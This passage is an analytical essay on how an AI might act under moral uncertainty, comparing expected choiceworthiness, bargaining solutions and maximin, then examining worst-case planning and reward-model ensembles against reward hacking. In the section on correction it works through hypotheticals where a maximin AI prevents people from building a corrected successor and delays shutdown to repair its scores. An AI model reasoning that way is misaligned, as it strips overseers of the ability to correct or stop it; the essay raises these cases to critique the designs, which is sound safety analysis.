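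A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. In the doomsday version, using the switch scores −1 on both theories. Doing nothing scores −X on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the other, where X is the number of people on the track. At equal credences, using the switch has the higher expected score when X is more than 2. If each theory is scaled to equal variance within this one decision, the agent uses the switch only when X is at least 31, because the doomsday option makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that a few deaths count for very little after scaling.

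Combining theories over several steps caused another problem. In one version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. According to VentureBeat's *Uber researchers investigate whether AI can behave ethically*, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning assumes that the best-scoring action will follow each step, but the theories can disagree about which action that is. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by basing each theory's learned values on what the combined agent would actually do next.

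Takeshita and colleagues applied Bogosian's procedure to language models in 2023. They trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a small model by current standards, one each on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgements, and gave the three equal credence. On a test of everyday moral judgements, the three models were right 76.5, 71.5 and 77.1 per cent of the time, and the combined model was right 82.3 per cent of the time. Three doctoral students in philosophy also assessed 16 pairs of actions. They agreed with the combined model on 14 pairs and with Delphi, a model trained directly on everyday moral judgements, on 13.

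The improvement over the separate models may have little to do with moral uncertainty, since averaging several imperfect classifiers often cancels some of their errors. The test contained no moral dilemmas, and Takeshita and colleagues did not compare averaging with maximin. The training examples also represented the theories only loosely. For instance, the utilitarian ones recorded only the wellbeing of the person described. All three students thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons for its answers.

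More recently, Szabo and Modgil worked through a case in which credences that vary between options make expected choiceworthiness violate weak Pareto. The hospital robot again chooses between the insulin in the left room and the patient in the right. Ordinary utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A second theory, with a credence of 0.4, scores them 4 and 3. The second theory includes a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but the robot has to calculate the value of the insulin. Because the robot is bad at such calculations, it multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 for any option where the theory relies on a calculation, then rescales the credences to add up to 1.

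In the left room both theories rely on calculation, so the robot's credences in them stay at 0.6 and 0.4. In the right room only ordinary utilitarianism does, and the robot's credence in it falls to 0.13. The expected scores are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right although both theories favour the left. Szabo and Modgil don't see this as a fault, because they think aggregation should take context into account.

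Harsanyi's theorem requires the weights in the sum to be the same for every option, but here they differ between the two rooms. This suggests another explanation for the robot's mistake: it is treating doubt about its own forecast as doubt about a moral theory. If it can't predict how long the blockade will last, it could instead lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin would save. Both theories might then favour the patient, and the robot could choose correctly without overruling either of them.

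## Can the theories bargain instead?

Expected choiceworthiness needs a common unit for the theories' scores, and an improbable theory with enormous stakes can still dominate it. Bargaining may avoid both problems. An AI could imagine a representative for each of its moral theories and do whatever the representatives would agree to. Two people can reach a deal without first working out which of them cares more, and neither can win just by claiming that the stakes are high.

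John Nash published the standard model of bargaining in 1950. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates it with talks between the European Union and a country that wants to join. The two sides must agree on the tariff the country will charge on European goods. Each agreement gives both sides a payoff, and the pairs of payoffs they can reach, including average payoffs from lotteries, make up the feasible set. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join, and the resulting payoffs are the disagreement point, d. Either side can force d by walking away, so neither will accept anything worse.

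A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from the feasible set, given d. For moral theories, let d_t be the score that theory t gives to the outcome if the representatives fail to agree. The theory's gain from option a is then t(a) − d_t.

### Three ways to settle a bargain

Nash's solution is the option with the largest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories and use the credences as exponents, so that more probable theories have more influence:

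$$\arg\max_{a}\; \prod_{t \in T} \big(t(a) - d_t\big)^{c(t)}$$

The AI considers only options that score at least d_t on every theory. Nash's original version has no exponents, and he proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: no available option is better for one party and worse for none.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same payoff.
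- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's scores does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options turn out to be unavailable but the chosen one remains, the parties stick with it.

Scale invariance is the main advantage for an AI that can't compare its theories. Multiplying all the consent theory's scores by ten, including its score for d, multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the choice either, because the score for d shifts by the same amount. The AI therefore needs neither level comparisons nor unit comparisons. A rule that ranked options by their scores alone could do without both only by letting one theory dictate, but Nash's rule also uses d.

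Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. Let m_t be the highest score that theory t gives to any option that leaves no theory below its disagreement score. Each party should get the same fraction of its best possible gain, and that fraction should be as large as possible:

$$\arg\max_{a}\; \min_{t \in T}\; \frac{t(a) - d_t}{m_t - d_t}$$

Kalai's egalitarian solution of 1977 compares the gains themselves:

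$$\arg\max_{a}\; \min_{t \in T}\; \big(t(a) - d_t\big)$$

This is maximin with the disagreement point as the baseline, so it again needs a common unit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also a form of maximin, on a scale from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at each theory's best acceptable option. Only Nash's solution does not judge an option by the theory it serves worst.

The table applies these rules to the three health programmes, with d at zero on every theory.

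| Rule | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product, equal weights | 54,000 | 75,000 | 44,800 | B |
| Nash product, weighted by credence | 75.2 | 49.7 | 37.9 | A |
| Smallest fraction of best gain (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.44 | B |
| Smallest gain (egalitarian) | 10 | 30 | 32 | C |

B wins under the equal-weight product because one small factor greatly lowers a product, and A's consent score is only 10. That factor hardly matters when credences are used as exponents. If the AI can use lotteries, a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B beats B under the equal-weight rule, with a product of about 78,900.

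Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's solution lacks monotonicity, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) recount. Strong monotonicity requires that nobody is worse off when new options become available and d stays the same. Suppose d is zero and two parties can have only (6, 6). Then (12, 4) becomes available too. The new option has a higher product, 48 rather than 36, so Nash's solution moves to it and the second party drops from 6 to 4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which satisfies only a weaker form of monotonicity, is a lottery between the two that gives the second party 4.8. The egalitarian solution stays at (6, 6) and satisfies strong monotonicity, but unlike Nash's solution it can violate strong Pareto.

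Monotonicity is attractive when the bargainers are people, because someone could fairly complain about losing out because the group's opportunities had improved. That reason does not apply to theories. If the two columns are equally probable theories with a common unit, moving to (12, 4) gains 6 points on one and loses 2 on the other, and it is hard to see why the AI should refuse.

The solutions also differ in how they treat a party that is easily satisfied. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two parties divide a pie. The first values a share x at x, and the second values the remaining 1 − x at √(1 − x), so the first few slices matter most to the second party. Nash's solution gives the first party two thirds of the pie. The other two give it 0.618 of the pie, so both parties score 0.618. Under Nash's solution, a moral theory on which the first few improvements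 matter most would likewise get less of a shared budget.

### Bargaining against averaging

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the credence-weighted Nash solution with expected choiceworthiness. They find that the Nash solution has two clear advantages over familiar rivals. It needs no comparisons between theories, and its result doesn't change when a theory is split into identical versions, because the versions' exponents add up to the original credence.

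Nash bargaining also finds compromises. Suppose two theories score three options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and d is the worst available score on each theory. The Nash solution is the middle option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Expected choiceworthiness picks it over the same range if the AI treats these numbers as a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat expected choiceworthiness, with the theories rescaled to a common range or variance, as the real alternative to bargaining. The two behave similarly in many cases.

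Expected choiceworthiness and the Nash solution give different results when an option can be divided. James has a fixed sum to give away and is unsure whether it would do more good against poverty or for animals. If each theory's score rises in a straight line with spending, maximising expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to one cause, unless there is an exact tie. The Nash solution, with d set at the worst scores, splits the money in proportion to his credences, and many donors feel drawn to such a split.

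Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this advantage is an illusion. The Nash product uses expected scores, so a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one cause or the other is exactly as good as splitting it. Few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. Ex ante maximin had the same fault in the choice between X, which scores (10, 0), Y, which scores (0, 10), and the safe option Z, which scores (3, 3). With d at zero and equal credences, the unweighted Nash product is 25 for a fair toss between X and Y, 9 for Z, and 0 for X or Y alone. Once the coin has landed, an AI that applied the rule again would toss it again.

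*Rational Bargaining* (2026) defines a bargaining solution as rational if some agent with expected-utility preferences would always choose what the solution picks. Such an agent randomises only when it is indifferent between the possible results. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution are not rational in this sense, because they can rank a lottery above each of its possible results.

Another objection concerns how the AI divides up its decisions. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Commonsense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

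| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories. If she treats them as separate decisions, with d at the worst scores, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can plan a whole life as one decision, and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, provided the two issues are separable on both theories.

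Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that the grouping need not be arbitrary, because an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both issues at once, so she should bargain over them together. This works for Jenny, but an AI may be able to decide on far longer plans than a person can. Two AIs with the same credences but different planning abilities could then make different moral choices for no moral reason.

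In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. But in the version they published later, they call bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues.

### A share for every theory

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should divide the money according to credence. Their Moral Marketplace Theory gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals. The disagreement point is the outcome if each spends its share on its favourite project. If a deal would benefit everyone, Nash's solution determines which deal they make.

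In one of their examples, Jane has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the scores under the two theories are 100 + 4d and 500 − 4d. Expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, so maximising it means giving everything to deworming. Maximin equalises the two scores by splitting the money evenly, whatever her credences. The marketplace splits the money 60 to 40. On the example's scale, that split has an expected score of 308, against 340 for giving everything to deworming, so following the intuition lowers the expected score by about 9 per cent.

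Deals matter when the representatives would otherwise spend their shares on opposing aims. Suppose Jane is instead torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the result as 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism. If the representatives spend their shares separately, the result scores 0 on both theories. The Nash solution is to spend everything on malaria nets, which scores 3 on both, although nets are not the best option on either theory.

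Some choices can't be divided like money. For these, a lottery picks which representative decides. Each one's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in its theory, and the representatives can make deals before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooded mine with ten giraffes in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The agent is evenly split between Peter Singer's view, which counts a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, which in this example counts it a quarter as much.

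| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Lowest score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |

Without a deal, the lottery has expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft beats that on both views, so the representatives agree to it. Expected choiceworthiness also favours blocking neither, while maximin blocks shaft A. (Kaczmarek and colleagues score blocking neither at 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of animals saved. With those scores the deal would be the same, but expected choiceworthiness would block shaft B.)

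If no deal is possible, the lottery can produce alarming results. An agent with credence 0.1 in a theory that recommends pushing a man in front of a trolley would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. In their alternative, the agent takes the action most likely to win the draw after any deals, so it would not push the man. In the health example, it would choose A.

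The marketplace also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Suppose someone is unsure whether Singer is right about the duty to give, and their other theory treats giving as optional. They may give only the share of their money that matches their credence in Singer's view and keep the rest, whereas maximin would require them to follow his view in full.

Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism as another advantage. If a religion promises that a donation will save a soul from eternal torment, multiplying all of that theory's values by ten, including the value of a soul, leaves the Nash solution unchanged. But this is only because the rule ignores how the stakes compare across theories. The solution would also stay the same if there were a good argument that the theory's concerns really were ten times as important.

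### What happens if the talks fail?

Every bargaining solution depends heavily on the disagreement point, d. In a real negotiation, d is what would happen if the parties failed to agree. Moral theories do not negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose d by the results it gives. They consider the worst available score on each theory, the random dictator, and an outside reference point such as doing nothing. The table shows how some of these choices affect the credence-weighted Nash solution in the health example if the AI can use lotteries.

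| Disagreement point | Scores at that point | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | A for certain |
| Worst available scores | 40, 35, 10 | A 98%, B 2% |
| Random dictator | 89.5, 59.75, 10.22 | A 99%, B 1% |
| Status quo | 30, 30, 20 | A 49%, B 51% |

The status quo has such a large effect because A scores 10 on the consent theory, below the present programme's 20. The consent representative can refuse any lottery whose expected consent score is below 20, whatever the AI's credence in the theory. If that credence fell from 0.01 to one in a billion, A's chance would rise only to 50 per cent. An improbable theory can therefore dominate the outcome through the disagreement point, even though Nash's solution ignores the size of its stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify this way that fanaticism can arise, and another in which the disagreement point is so bad on the probable theory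 that its representative will accept almost anything.

Using the worst available scores avoids the veto but lets irrelevant proposals change the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker torn between caring about all species and caring only about humans. On those two views, cash transfers score (10, 10), vegan leaflets (20, 0) and eradicating a disease (15, 9). With equal credences, the disease project wins. Then someone applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals in search of a migraine cure, which scores (−50, 0). Nobody would fund this, but it lowers the worst all-species score from 10 to −50. The product of gains over the worst scores is now 600 for cash transfers and 585 for the disease project, so cash transfers win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from options that no other option beats on every view, which excludes the rat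 experiment.

Threats are a more serious problem when the parties are people or their AI agents. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 points and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution and the egalitarian solution both give them 5 each. If one party can commit to an act that would reduce the other's payoff by 6 points if the talks fail, the disagreement point d becomes (−6, 0), and both solutions give the threatened party 2 points and the threatener 8. The threatener gains 3 points without carrying out the threat, so parties have an incentive to become better at hurting people.

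In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor looks for ways to weaken this incentive. He or she criticises an approach in which each player picks a fallback strategy in case bargaining fails, and the two fallbacks together determine d. Diffractor proposes "kinder fallback points", but presents them as promising options rather than a solution.

The marketplace has a more principled answer. Each representative owns a share of the resources, and the disagreement point is the outcome if each spends its share as its theory really recommends, so a bluff gains nothing. Views whose sincere recommendations hurt others are still a problem. A group that truly wants to spend its share on making its neighbours miserable gets a strong bargaining position without threatening anyone. The marketplace therefore needs limits on what owners may do with their shares. Bargaining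 cannot supply those limits, because the parties would have to bargain over them from some earlier disagreement point.

When a single AI weighs moral theories, threats are easy to exclude because the designer sets d and the theories cannot act. But the designer's choice of d may determine the outcome. Maximin has the same problem with its baseline, and Nash's solution avoids only the part of the problem that concerns units.

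### Same inputs, different answers

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that makes these disagreements easy to see. A user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, in proportion to the user's credences. Each worldview gives a weight to concerns such as animals, future people, justice and avoiding risk. The tool scores 19 hypothetical charitable projects by combining these weights with each project's features, and the user chooses a method for dividing the money.

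In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It gave about two thirds of the parliament's seats to utilitarians of various kinds, based on a 2019 survey in which 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. The parliament considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes. Following the most probable worldview sent the money to preventing catastrophes. Expected choiceworthiness divided it between shrimp welfare and AI safety, and ranked-choice voting gave it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across causes. Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace spread it most widely and gave similar results.

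Large numbers can still sway Nash bargaining in the tool. When Rethink Priorities increased tenfold the scale of one project, a campaign to raise awareness of threats to human survival, both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining came to favour it, while approval voting did not. Scale invariance protects the result only when all of a theory's scores are multiplied by the same factor, but here one project's score grew relative to the others within each worldview that gave it value.

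A later version, Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, includes maximin. Its six worldviews include utilitarianism, libertarianism and a "rule of rescue" that puts people in immediate danger first. With equal seats and a budget for infectious disease, maximising expected choiceworthiness put a slight majority of the money into vaccine projects. Maximin put more of it into antiviral drugs, which two of the worldviews strongly favoured.

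Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, used the original tool to compare methods more systematically. Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, tried several sets of credences, including equal credence in every worldview. With the same moral and factual assumptions, each of the three cause areas received at least 75 per cent of the money under some method, and sometimes nearly all of it. Adding a single pest control project to a parliament of consequentialists substantially changed the result under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, but made little difference under the other methods.

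Davis concludes that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory, at least for someone with low credence in many theories. Many of the methods are also incomplete. Approval voting requires a threshold for what counts as acceptable, and bargaining requires deciding how stubborn the representatives should be. Davis asks whether a theory that demands nearly all the resources is more like a tough coalition partner or like a terrorist whom a parliament would exclude.

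These results show that a designer can't assume different rules will lead to the same choice in practice. They don't show which charity is best, because the projects and their scores are invented. Davis takes the uncertainty as a reason to diversify, which is sensible for a donor who can divide their money but doesn't help with a choice between programmes A, B and C.

A benchmark called *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide evidence to the contrary. It has 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions, such as whether to limit or accelerate the development of autonomous weapons. Cobben, Huang and colleagues compared three measures of the best outcome: the sum of the two payoffs, the lower payoff, and the Nash product of gains over each party's worst payoff. All three gave the same best outcomes in 90 per cent of scenarios.

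This agreement comes largely from the structure of the games. Each has only four outcomes, and the two parties face mirror-image choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total and also treats both sides equally, so the measures agree. All the exceptions occurred in Chicken, where each side wants the other to back down. Mutual cooperation there often has the same sum as an outcome in which only one side gives way, but its minimum and product are higher. The health programmes lack this symmetry because the consent theory's scores are low throughout and move in the opposite direction to the others. Maximin, bargaining and averaging are likely to agree when the option with the highest total also divides it evenly, and a designer then hardly needs to choose between them.

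### Simulating an agreement between people

Bargaining has a stronger moral basis when the parties are the people whom a decision affects. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should aim at what those people would agree to under ideal conditions. They suggest the Nash product as one way to measure how good an agreement is. Working out the ideal agreement is usually too expensive, so the AI picks a cheaper method m that leads to an arrangement x_m, taking the method's cost C into account:

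$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

Here Δu_i is person i's gain over not cooperating. The methods range from asking the people themselves, to simulating their negotiation, to following an existing rule. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 pm but every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI that understands the rule as a stand-in for their agreement would allow the party.

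Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an absent colleague's protected file without permission. In the easy half, following the rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that reasoned from rules used few words but did well only on the easy cases, while models that simulated a negotiation used the most words and were almost always right. When prompted to choose a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, models stayed highly accurate and used an intermediate number of words. This prompt helped the smallest model most.

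The near-perfect score for simulated bargaining shows that models can carry out this reasoning when told to, but not that its conclusions are morally right, because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and set the correct answers by asking what a bargain would produce. They also designed the cases to involve mutual benefit. Harder tests would include conflicts like the health programmes, where every choice leaves someone worse off than another choice would.

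The formula also loses the main advantage of Nash's solution, because subtracting costs from benefits requires a common unit. If the AI doubles the scale on which it measures one person's gains, the product doubles but the cost stays the same, so the AI may switch to a more expensive method even though nothing about the people has changed. The AI also needs to know what "not cooperating" would mean for each person. For the residents of a city, it could mean the present programme, no programme, or whatever the most powerful group would impose.

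## Does worst-case planning make an AI safer?

Worst-case planning can make an AI safer when one of its candidate reward functions is right but it doesn't know which. Maximising the minimum reward across the candidates then helps protect the AI against following a wrong one. How well this works depends mainly on which functions are in the candidate set and where each function's zero point is.

### A zero at shutdown

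One design for a low-impact AI uses shutdown as the baseline. The AI works out how well each value model would expect things to go if it shut down immediately, and sets that score to zero. Let O be what the AI knows about its situation, π its policy and x the outcome. The AI chooses

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\in T}\;\mathbb{E}[t(x)\mid O,\pi], \qquad \text{where } \mathbb{E}[t(x)\mid O,\text{shutdown}]=0 \text{ for every } t$$

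Shutting down scores zero on every value model, so the AI never chooses a policy with a negative expected score on any of them. Suppose a delivery robot has one value model that counts parcels and another that counts damage to lawns. Driving across the grass delivers ten parcels and scores (10, −1), so the robot would rather shut down. Keeping to the road delivers six and scores (6, 0). Its lowest score is also 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to shutting down.

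A designer can break such ties by adding a small multiple ε of a task objective u:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid O,\pi]+\min_{t\in T}\mathbb{E}[t(x)\mid O,\pi]\Big)$$

The AI now accepts small losses to do the task, up to a limit. If a policy improves u by 100 points compared with shutting down and ε is 0.01, the AI will accept an expected loss of at most 1 point on any value model.

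Without the extra term, the AI does nothing if the candidate set contains both a value model and its exact opposite. Any policy that gains 5 points on one loses 5 on the other, so no policy has a better worst case than shutting down. With the extra term, the AI can act, but only within the limit set by ε. A designer who keeps adding candidates to be safe will therefore tend to get an AI that does nothing.

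Leaving out a candidate value model is also dangerous, because the design's guarantee covers only the models in the set. If nobody thought to include a model in which lawns matter, the robot would drive across the grass.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so its value depends on what the AI knows. Suppose the AI doesn't know which of two cities it is in. A policy that sacrifices clean air for jobs in one city and jobs for clean air in the other could average above zero on both value models, even though each city would lose something important. The AI therefore needs to know everything its designers know about their own situation, which they can't fully write down. It must also forecast what people would do after a shutdown, including whether they would build a better AI.

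Telling the AI more also has a drawback. The more O already settles, the less the AI can learn about which value model is right from later evidence, such as the observation in the earlier example with X, Y and Z.

### Would the AI accept correction?

An AI that follows maximin can have a reason to resist correction if one of the value models it considers is wrong. Suppose it expects people to discover the mistake and build a successor that ignores the wrong model. If it helps people and leaves them free to build the successor, the outcome scores 10 on the right model and 1 on the wrong one. If it helps them less and prevents the successor, the outcome scores 4 on both. Maximin chooses to prevent the successor because the worst score is then 4 instead of 1.

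A defender of the design can reply that the baseline already includes what people would do after a shutdown, such as building the successor, so the outcome won't score lower than shutdown under the right model. That is true in the example, because 4 is more than 0. But people have lost 6 points and the ability to correct the mistake, so the AI does no net harm only by that measure. If the successor's value model isn't in the set, even that is no longer guaranteed.

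Another problem is that maximin can put most of an AI's effort into a value model that is hard to satisfy. Suppose the AI has 100 units of effort, and each unit adds 1 point on an easy model or 0.1 on a hard one. Maximin equalises the two scores by spending about 91 units on the hard model. Scoring shutdown as zero on both models doesn't prevent this, because it gives them a common zero point but not a common unit. A soft minimum, which behaves more like a sum when resources are scarce and approaches maximin as they grow, would reduce the effect.

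The AI may not shut down when told to, either. While pursuing the task objective u, it may have slightly lowered the score on some value model. If someone then presses the shutdown button, the AI may take this as evidence that u is wrong. The last formula then gives it a reason to repair the damage first, by raising whichever score is lowest. The limit on expected losses still applies, but few people would want to rely on the AI's calculations after deciding to turn it off. A defence of the design is that it aims at low impact and that engineers can add a separate way to shut the AI down. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means maximin doesn't provide the safeguard people would most want if the candidate set were wrong.

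### How much must the designer specify?

Including the right reward function may take a lot of information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy for the true reward function. The proxy is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†. An untrained policy would achieve at least V†, so acting randomly is safe, and the danger comes from the agent's competence at maximising the proxy.

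They prove that a proxy r̂ can be safe only if it carries enough information about the true reward r*:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

I is the information in bits. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises a function unrelated to it. D measures how far apart two probabilities are. The number p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Roughly, the designer must identify a safe outcome and then many alternatives, because most safe outcomes will be unattainable.

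The size of the bound varies widely. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, the designer would need at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues consider a harder case, where a coding agent's outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

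The proof assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes but none between clusters. The assumption that nothing generalises between clusters is the most doubtful step, since people's judgements about very different outcomes often rest on the same few concerns.

Marklund and colleagues' result applies to one version of maximin, though they don't discuss maximin themselves. If an AI gives each outcome the lowest score that any function in a fixed set gives it, those lowest scores form a single fixed reward function, so taking a minimum doesn't avoid the need for information. The shutdown design has a similar difficulty, although the theorem doesn't directly cover it because its baseline depends on the environment. The design's candidate set must be broad enough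 to contain the right function but narrow enough to let the AI act.

More hopefully, the paper also shows that if the agent stays close enough to a harmless starting policy, even a proxy with very little information can improve on that policy, under a mild condition. Many systems that researchers have built combine worst-case planning with a familiar starting point of this kind.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

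*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) generated the candidate set from the designer's mistakes. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target by dirt paths and avoid grass where possible, but forgets about lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive through lava, because the function doesn't penalise it.

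Their robot treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted. A true reward function is likely if the written one would have produced good behaviour by its standard in the training environment. That environment contained no lava, so functions that penalise lava heavily fit as well as functions that ignore it. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from this probability distribution and plans for the worst of them:

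$$\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{i}\;\big(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)-c_i\big)$$

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) measures its features, such as how much grass it crosses, and wᵢ contains the weights the i-th sampled function gives those features. The offset cᵢ sets that function's zero point.

The robot needs the offset because its choice would otherwise depend on which path is arbitrarily given a score of zero. Suppose path 1 beats path 2 by 5 points on one sampled function and loses by 1 point on another. If path 2 is set to zero, path 1 scores (5, −1) and the robot takes path 2. If path 1 is set to zero, path 2 scores (−5, 1) and the robot takes path 1.

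Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when the sampled functions disagree strongly.
- **Average features in training.** The robot falls back on the kind of path it would have taken there.
- **All the paths available.** The offset is a logarithmic total over every path, so the robot prefers paths that compare well with the alternatives on every sampled function.

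The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

They also compared taking the minimum once for a whole path with taking it separately at every step. Suppose one sampled function gives −1 to mud and 0 to sand, and another does the reverse. A path that crosses one square of each scores −1 if the robot takes the minimum over the whole path, and −2 if it takes it at every step. With the stepwise minimum, the robot is in effect planning for a reward function worse than any in the sample. The stepwise minimum was still much more reliable in the tests, probably because each danger has to appear in only one sampled function, whereas the whole-path minimum needs a single function that contains all of them.

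The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest tests, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In the hardest tests, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no indicator for lava. In all of these tests, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written function literally. It did less well when the designer's function relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

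Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robots hit lava but did not measure how much reward the cautious robot gave up. They acknowledge that it would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest having the robot ask the designer about anything it doesn't recognise. Asking takes a little time but may rule out a wrong reward function, which worst-case planning does not do.

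Another early design applies the worst case to models of how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that learns with the help of a mentor and plans for the worst model it finds plausible. By making the agent pessimistic enough, the designer can bring the probability that it avoids causing unprecedented events as close to 1 as they like. This has an advantage over listing prohibitions because nobody has to define which events are bad.

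The agent still does at least as well as its mentor, so its pessimism doesn't stop it from being useful. But the guarantee covers every unprecedented event in the chosen class, including welcome ones. A medical AI of this kind might match its mentor's treatments and never try a new cure. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm is feasible only with a very simple set of models, so it isn't practical for a powerful agent.

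### Worst cases against reward hacking

Engineers have used the same kind of caution to guard against reward hacking in language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between their scores.

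Suppose an answer deserves a score of 5 and three reward models give it 12, 8 and 5. The mean is 8.3, so training on the mean would still favour the answer because two of the models overestimate it. The lowest score is 5, which is correct. Coste and colleagues point out that using the lowest score protects against overestimates as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate.

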